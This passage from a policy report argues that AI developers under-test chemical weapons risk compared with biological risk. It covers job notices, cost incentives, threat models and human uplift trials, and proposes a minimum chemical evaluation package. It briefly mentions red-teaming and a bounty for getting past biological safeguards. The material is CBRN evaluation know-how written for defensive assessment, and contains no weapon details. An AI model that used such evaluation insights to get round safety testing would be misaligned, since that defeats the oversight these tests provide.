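Government job cuts could help developers in the short run, because people who lose those jobs may apply to AI companies. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that talent is choosing the private sector over government, but doesn't say how many of them left government jobs. However, hiring an experienced chemist doesn't replace the government laboratory where that person spent years learning. If those laboratories shrink, developers will eventually have fewer people to hire.

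### What the job notices ask for

Developers' hiring shows which expertise they are looking for. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives. A job board dates its copy of the notice, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), to 13 January, before Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card with its single heading on chemical risks. Konrad (2026) wrote about the notice eight days later in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* Larger outlets covered it in March, including Semafor in *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026).

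The first duty in Anthropic's job listing is to design evaluations of what models can do with chemical weapons and explosives. The company asks for a relevant PhD and at least five to eight years of defence work, and names the OPCW and national laboratories as useful backgrounds. The salary is $245,000 to $285,000 a year, well above the cap of just under $200,000 on most US civil service salaries.

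That is strong evidence that Anthropic wanted to test chemistry more seriously. But the person hired would also study how attackers might use a model, review users' conversations, help build filters and respond to emergencies. The notice asks for experience with chemical weapons "and/or" explosives, so Anthropic could have hired an explosives expert who knew little about chemical weapons. By comparison, outside organisations were already writing tests for biology.

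Anthropic reposted its job notice *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) on 28 April. It is unclear whether the company had struggled to fill the job or wanted a second person. Axios reports that by July Anthropic was also advertising for analysts in chemicals and explosives, among 32 openings for people to prevent various kinds of misuse. In an earlier BBC article, republished by MyJoyOnline, Anthropic said the policy job resembled others it had created in sensitive areas. So the company may have been adding specialists in every dangerous field, rather than making up for neglecting chemistry in particular.

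OpenAI's job notices combine the two fields but mostly describe biology. The best-known, *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk*, offered about $460,000. Konrad quotes one of its duties, making decisions "within the bio risk domain", which makes the job sound more biological than it was, because other duties covered the misuse of both biology and chemistry. The emphasis on biology is clearer in the qualifications, which mainly asked for skill in machine learning and listed biosecurity and computational biology as welcome extras, but did not mention chemistry. The job was to build safeguards rather than to evaluate models.

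The imbalance is clearer in OpenAI's job notice, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*. OpenAI wants "an expert in biological and chemical risks" to lead red-teaming "for biosafety". The specialist would write questions about the misuse of biology and run the "bio bounty", which pays outsiders who get past OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, so a chemist could apply. But most of the subjects listed are biological, such as microbiology and synthetic biology, and the notice doesn't mention a chemical bounty.

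OpenAI has also advertised for someone to write rules on how its models should answer questions about biology and chemistry, including how to make chemicals. It describes the job as combining biosecurity, AI safety and policy. Another OpenAI post, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, is for someone to build evaluations. A job board's summary of the requirements lists machine-learning skills but neither biology nor chemistry.

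Job notices don't show everyone who works at a company. OpenAI may already employ chemists, or hire them as consultants without advertising. Konrad also points out that large AI companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts. But when a notice has "biological and chemical" at the top and "bio" in most of the duties, the company probably sees chemistry as a small part of a biological job.

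### How an early lead can last

These differences can reinforce each other. Suppose a funder who worries about pandemics pays biologists to write tests for AI models. Developers use the tests, which creates jobs for more biologists, and students who want to work on AI safety learn that biosecurity is a career. When a developer has a new model ready, it already has biological tests, people who can interpret them and scores from earlier models to compare with, so it runs the tests again. The funder sees a productive field and gives it more money.

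This loop can continue even if everyone in it believes chemical weapons are dangerous. A young chemist who asks about evaluations may find that people assume the question is about biology, as happened to the chemist whose online post argued for separate tests. Some of these chemists will presumably learn biosecurity instead, or work on something else.

The cost of building a new test strengthens the loop. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good chemical test costs $500,000 to create and $20,000 to run, while a biological test already exists and also costs $20,000 to run.

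| How many times developers will use the chemical test | Cost per use, including a share of the building cost | Compared with rerunning the biological test |
|---|---|---|
| Once | $520,000 | 26 times as much |
| 20 times, by one developer | $45,000 | 2.25 times as much |
| 100 times, by five developers | $25,000 | 1.25 times as much |

A team with a release date next month will look at the first row and rerun the biological test, but an organisation that serves the whole industry can plan for the last row. The lack of an equivalent of SecureBio for chemical weapons could therefore matter a lot. Developers would be better off sharing the cost of a new test, even if each is making a sensible choice on its own.

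### Did the money follow the risk?

The same history also fits a different explanation. Biology may have more tests because people correctly judged that a pandemic would be worse than a chemical attack, and put more resources into it. Open Philanthropy chose biosecurity as part of its work on global catastrophes, years before language models could help anyone in a laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that biological attacks worried him most, and that a major one could cause millions of casualties or more, as Axios recounts.

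The existence of the loop doesn't refute this explanation, because a sound judgement about severity could have started it. OpenAI published its argument from severity only after it had biological tests, but that doesn't refute the explanation either. OpenAI may have been explaining a judgement it had held for years, or justifying a habit. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they predict different behaviour.

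| Situation | If a lack of people and tools is the reason | If a judgement about severity is the reason | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free chemical test becomes available | Developers run it | Developers may leave it out, since the result wouldn't matter much | xAI and Google DeepMind published chemical results, but Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations on Opus 4 and OpenAI ran none on Astra |
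| A developer gains access to chemists | It tests chemistry more, even though it still thinks biology is worse | It tests chemistry more only when the chemical danger grows or biology needs less attention | Anthropic added chemical experts and still ranked biology first, but its models had also become more capable |
| A developer chooses tests within biology | It uses whatever exists, including general biology questions | It concentrates on the abilities that matter for a pandemic | Developers do both, with SecureBio's virology test and with LAB-Bench |

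The first row is the best evidence that a lack of tools doesn't explain the gap in testing. WMDP's chemistry section has been free since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic may have thought it too uninformative to use, but they had the money to commission something better. Anthropic said the chemical tests were missing for Opus 4 because it was prioritising biology, and it didn't mention any difficulty finding chemists.

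The second row is weak evidence the other way. Amodei's essay, the first job notice and the first chemical red-teaming all date from the first four months of 2026, so Anthropic expanded its chemical work while its chief executive still considered biology the greater danger. But its staff may have concluded that models had become good enough to make a smaller risk worth testing. Internal records could settle this if they show whether anyone proposed a chemical test for Opus 4 and why managers turned it down. The gap followed from a judgement about risk only if managers rejected a proposed test because the harm was too small, rather than because nobody could write it in time.

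A funder could also find out which explanation is right by paying for a good chemical test and offering it free to every developer, along with chemists to interpret the results. If OpenAI started using it within a release or two, the lack of a ready-made test had probably held it back. If OpenAI declined and kept relying on biology, severity would be the better explanation.

The two explanations can apply to different developers, or to the same developer at different times. Severity can explain why testing for biology came first more easily than why there is still so little testing for chemistry. A lack of people is a weak excuse for OpenAI, which can offer one researcher $460,000 and so could pay a few chemists to write questions. Developers that depend on public benchmarks have less choice. xAI took its only chemical questions from WMDP, so a better free test would probably change what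 xAI measures sooner than what OpenAI measures.

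## What a rigorous chemical assessment would need

A developer could assess chemical weapons risk properly by taking most of its method from biological risk assessments. It would need to describe the attacker it has in mind, write tests of practical chemistry around harmless tasks, have working chemists take the same tests, run a controlled trial with people, set a threshold for chemistry alone, and report the chemical results separately. Someone has already tried a version of each step, but participants in the only chemical trial wrote plans and did no laboratory work.

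### Deciding who the attacker is

A threat model describes who might attack, what they have to work with and how much harm they want to do. The choice of attacker can reverse the usual order of priorities, because a developer that starts from what one person could do at home will test different things from one that starts from the worst possible attack. The developers of Apertus, a family of medium-sized open-weight models, assumed a moderately skilled person working at home (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). They included chemical weapons but left out biological weapons, because such a person wouldn't have the specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the components are too hard to get. They add that tests for biological and nuclear weapons matter for frontier models.

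The most detailed chemical threat model is in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The attacker is one person with $7,500 who wants to cause at least 100 casualties. The attacker has passed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but hasn't finished a chemistry degree. Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no training, who couldn't act on an AI model's instructions, and people with more training, who could already plan an attack without one.

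One hundred casualties is close to the scale of harm in California's law but far below the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The threat model also fits only the lower thresholds, CB-1 and High. For CB-2 and Critical, a developer would need to describe a different attacker, such as a well-funded team trying to invent a new chemical weapon, and would need quite different tests.

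### Practical tests on harmless tasks

A practical test would have a model troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work. Suppose a chemist tries to make a harmless dye and gets half the expected amount, in the wrong colour. The model gets her notes, a photograph and an instrument reading, and has to work out what went wrong. If chemists took such problems from their own unpublished notebooks, a model couldn't answer from memory. OpenAI already has a biological test of this kind, so a chemical version wouldn't need a new method.

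Amazon has a small part of such a test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) used a set of chemical images that specialists had collected. The specialists also wrote prompts about each chemical, accurate answers to the safe questions, and criteria for when a model should refuse the dangerous ones. The test therefore partly measures refusal, and if Amazon combined the results into one score, that score could rise because the model understood more or because it refused more.

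Developers could also test how well people answer practical questions with and without a model, which is a cheap step between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets that experts had also taken, beginners with a model beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners were not making full use of them. A chemical version would need questions and volunteers, but no laboratory.

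### Scores from working chemists

A chemical test needs a human score for comparison. The human score on WMDP's chemistry section comes from two experts, which is far too few. If chemists' scores typically vary by about 15 points around their average, the average of five chemists has a margin of error of almost 19 points, and the average of 20 has a margin of about 7 points.

The choice of chemists matters as well as the number. University chemists mostly work with small batches, while process chemists in factories know what goes wrong in large ones. If a developer recruited only university chemists, they might do badly on questions about production, and the model would look better than it was. The chemists should have the same time and internet access as the people in a trial, but no AI model. If they used one, the developer would be comparing its model with another company's.

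### The biological trial to copy

The best example of a laboratory trial comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in which they used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose their own supplies from a list that included things they didn't need.

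The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

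Zhang and colleagues had found a fourfold improvement on tasks done at a computer. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. Still, a developer that ran only a desk-based chemical study could badly overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Newer models might do better, because developers have far surpassed the mid-2025 models that the volunteers used.

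A chemical trial could copy several features of the trial by Hong and colleagues. They registered their main measure before the trial began, and the staff who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from. They also made the tasks biologically unrelated so that nobody could combine the products into something dangerous, a precaution that a chemical trial would need too.

### How many people a chemical trial would need

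Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Far fewer people succeeded, and at the observed success rates the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To plan a chemical trial, suppose that 5% of beginners would succeed without a model and that the developer wants to detect a rise to 15%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

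n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)²

The first bracket reflects the two error rates, the second reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the size of the rise. The formula gives about 137 people per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 140. The trial would therefore need 280 people, nearly twice as many as Hong and colleagues had.

The table shows how quickly the cost grows as the rise gets smaller. It assumes each person attends for 156 hours, as in the biological trial, and earns $25 an hour, an invented figure.

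| Rise in success the trial should detect | People in each group | Total hours | Pay for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 25% | 49 | 15,288 | About $0.4 million |
| From 5% to 15% | 140 | 43,680 | About $1.1 million |
| From 5% to 10% | 435 | 135,720 | About $3.4 million |

Laboratory space, supplies and staff would add a lot to these sums. Halving the rise that a study is designed to detect roughly triples the number of people it needs, so a developer can't afford to look for every small effect. But if chemical tasks took two weeks rather than eight, which is plausible because nobody has to wait for cells to grow, pay for the 280 people would fall to about $280,000. Researchers could also use fewer people if they scored how far each person got, rather than only whether they finished. They would need about 63 people in each group to detect a difference of half a standard deviation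 in that score, but they would have to argue that getting further matters even if the person never finishes the task.

A pilot would be worth paying for before the full trial. If only 1% of beginners can finish a chemical task, almost nobody will succeed in either group and the trial will waste most of its money. However, Hong and colleagues ran pilots and still overestimated how many people would succeed.

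Developers don't have to repeat such a trial for every model. Ho and Berg suggest running expensive studies at regular intervals, such as every six months, and a developer could use cheaper tests in between. Developers can also share the cost. The biological trial had three funders, including the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum.

### The nearest chemical equivalent

Human uplift trials are rare even for biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists only one, Anthropic's test of whether people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. The closest chemical counterpart is the study by Gupta and colleagues, which had separate groups for all four kinds of weapon.

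In the chemical part, 137 people wrote attack plans. Forty-seven had only the internet, 45 had an unreleased model from the start, and the other 45 planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. This let the researchers separate help with making a plan from help with improving one. Chemists rated the science and specialists in terrorism or policing rated the practical side, without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

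The model gave no material uplift in chemistry. It didn't measurably improve the science in people's plans, though those who revised their plans with it came close to the threshold for material uplift on the practical side. Biology showed no material uplift either, so a developer using biology as a proxy would have reached the right conclusion about chemistry, but would have missed that the model crossed the threshold in the radiological case. Experts also judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's in 69% of chemical cases but only 19% of biological ones. Different experts judged each field, and the chemists may have been more generous, but the gap is large, and testing only biology would hide it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each kind of weapon independently.

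The chemists' estimates of whether an attack would work are less convincing. On average, they gave the plans an 11% chance of releasing the chemical and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every release would cause at least 100 casualties. Yet in the START data that Gupta and colleagues cite, attackers used a chemical in 214 cases and caused 100 or more casualties in only 11, or about 5%. The imagined attack had a crowded target, which may explain some of the difference. But nobody carried out the plans, so the chemists couldn't find out whether their estimates were wrong.

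### A threshold for chemistry alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons together, and Amazon has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Shanghai researchers set a separate threshold for chemistry, as *Mind the Chemical Gap* points out, but it is only the expert score on WMDP's chemistry test. Every model they tested passed it, so it no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

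A better threshold would specify a rise in people's success on a practical task and whether that rise is absolute or relative. In the biological trial, a rough calculation from the counts suggests that the models could have raised success on the core tasks by at most about 7 percentage points, which could reassure a developer with a threshold of 10 points. But the same data are consistent with the models making success 2.6 times as likely, so a developer worried about a doubling couldn't rule it out.

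A larger trial might still not rule out a large effect. If 7 of 140 people in each group succeeded, the data would still be consistent with the model making success 2.8 times as likely. To rule out a doubling, a developer would need either a much larger trial or an easier task, on which more people succeed. It should therefore decide how large an increase would matter before it designs the trial, which also stops it from picking a threshold that its model happens to pass.

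### What the law and secrecy allow

A chemical trial would have to use harmless stand-ins, because the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the most dangerous chemicals and no ethics board would let beginners make them. The researchers would then have to argue that the stand-ins were relevant to real chemical weapons.

Researchers could support that argument by asking chemists with defence experience which skills a beginner would most lack, and whether the stand-in task requires them. They could then give the task to those chemists and to ordinary students. If the two groups did equally well, the task would probably be missing something important. Even a good stand-in can mislead. Ho and Berg warn that laboratory trials may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or if the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. Trials may also underestimate uplift because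 volunteers have less time and determination than a real attacker.

Harmless tasks also make secrecy easier to manage. A planning study produces dangerous documents that someone has to keep secure. The chemical part of the study by Gupta and colleagues involved 137 original attack plans and 45 revised ones. A trial based on making a dye produces no attack plans, and its questions and methods could be published in full, whereas publishing questions about weapons might tell an attacker which problems matter and how experts solve them.

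However, the reasons for choosing a stand-in may be sensitive, because a detailed explanation of how a harmless task resembles making a weapon would inform an attacker. Staff with security clearances could check those reasons privately and publish only their conclusion, much as US nuclear weapons staff share limited results with Anthropic. The trial's results also need a similar review before publication. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' results before approving publication. Two of that trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so a chemical trial might do better to keep funders off its own board.

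A government laboratory could also host the trial. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, funded the small biological trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), and OpenAI provided access to its models. Gupta and colleagues report that participants with AI seemed to do better, but only ten people took part, too few to show whether the difference was more than luck. The trial combined a developer's models, a laboratory and an institution used to handling secrets, all of which a chemical trial would need.

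### Reporting chemistry separately

Some developers already assess chemical weapons risk separately from biological weapons risk. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a model called Beam, but gives much less evidence for chemistry than for biology. Its biological conclusion draws on tests of knowledge, agent tasks, refusal tests and a trial with people. For chemistry, the developers report only the WMDP quiz, and they acknowledge that a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone develop or use a weapon. Separate assessments at least let readers see this gap, which is harder when a developer reports one conclusion for both fields.

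*STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, already proposes a standard for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent system cards with this standard and found that all of them were weak on example test questions and on test conditions. For chemistry, developers could easily fix the first problem by publishing harmless test questions. A developer that ran no chemical tests could say so under its chemistry heading.

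### What the OPCW's advisers propose

The OPCW's scientific advisers recommend that it build its own ability to evaluate the opportunities and risks of automated laboratories, with regular technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. They also recommend that it keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical production, especially tools available without identity checks. OPCW staff could then contact these companies, explain the treaty and encourage them to add safeguards.

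The advisers suggest that companies adapt the "red-flag" tests that Pannu and colleagues proposed in 2025 for AI models that work with biological data. Before releasing a tool, a company would check it for specific abilities that could significantly help with the most harmful kinds of misuse. Finding one would be a reason to stop and investigate, though the test doesn't measure how large the danger is. The advisers suggest combining these tests with identity checks and with filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals.

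These proposals concern specialised chemistry software more than chatbots. The advisers accept that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but they think it could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. This may be its most useful role, because its chemists could help to decide which abilities should count as warning signs and whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for a dangerous one. AI companies are poorly placed to make these judgements alone.

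### A test of detection

A full assessment could also measure whether a model helps defenders. *Mind the Chemical Gap* recommends and specifies a test in which a model looks for signs of a weapons programme in public information. The designers would mix well-documented past programmes with similar-looking factories that turned out to be innocent. They would score how many programmes the model finds, how often it raises a false alarm and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. They would publish the test so that others could repeat it.

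False alarms deserve the most attention, because a test with equal numbers of innocent and guilty factories would make a model look far more useful than it is. Suppose a model finds every weapons programme but wrongly flags 5% of innocent factories. On a test with 100 factories of each kind, it would raise 105 alarms, and 95% of them would be correct. But if only two of 1,000 factories had a secret programme, the model would flag both along with about 50 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The designers should therefore include many more innocent factories than guilty ones, or at least report what share of alarms would be correct when programmes are rare.

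A model has probably read about famous cases in training, so it could recognise Iraq's programme in the 1980s from memory without detecting it from the evidence. Designers could change names and dates, or use the few cases that became public after the model's training ended. Publishing the test would make it easier for later models to memorise, and a government with a secret programme could study it to learn what analysts look for. Keeping part of the test private would help with both problems, but it would reduce the openness that the specification asks for.

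### A minimum package and a full programme

A developer could start with a much smaller effort than everything described so far.

| | Minimum package | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A lone beginner with a small budget | Also a well-funded team trying to invent a new weapon |
| Tests of the model | WMDP's chemistry section and 100 practical questions | Also images, instrument readings, large batches and long agent tasks |
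| Baseline | 20 working chemists | Separate baselines for laboratory and factory chemists |
| Tests with people | Five chemical weapons experts question the model for three days | Also a laboratory trial with about 280 beginners |
| Threshold | A score that triggers further testing | A stated rise in people's success, chosen before the trial |
| Reporting | A separate heading for chemistry | Also full details of the method and an outside check |
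| Help for defenders | None | A test of detection |

The minimum package would be cheap, at $129,000 under invented but plausible rates. If each of the 100 questions takes a chemist five hours to write and check, and 20 chemists then spend a day answering them, the work would take 660 hours and cost $99,000 at $150 an hour. Hiring five weapons experts for three days at $250 an hour would add $30,000. A larger set of questions that several companies could share would cost more, and developers would still have to find the experts.

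The full programme is harder to justify for every developer. The laboratory trial alone would probably cost several million dollars, and its result would be out of date within a year or two. Developers can use the minimum package to decide whether the trial is worth running. They can wait if their model does no better than students on the practical questions, but a shared trial starts to look worth the money if the model beats most of the chemists.

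Most questions in a better chemical test can be about ordinary chemistry, so the concern that such tests would guide attackers is a poor reason not to test. It is a good reason not to publish the few questions that must be about weapons. Those could stay with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already keeps its chemistry questions private.

A more serious objection is that chemical testing would take people away from biology, where a mistake could do more harm. The overlap in staff is smaller than it might seem. Virologists wouldn't write the chemistry questions, and Gupta and colleagues used the same 32 security specialists across the different kinds of weapon, so adding chemistry required only 12 more technical experts. But few people know how to run laboratory trials with beginners, and nearly all of them work in biology. Their one large trial tested models from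 mid-2025 and needs repeating with newer ones. If a chemical trial would delay that, the biological trial should go first. The minimum package doesn't need these people, so it needn't wait for the biological trial.
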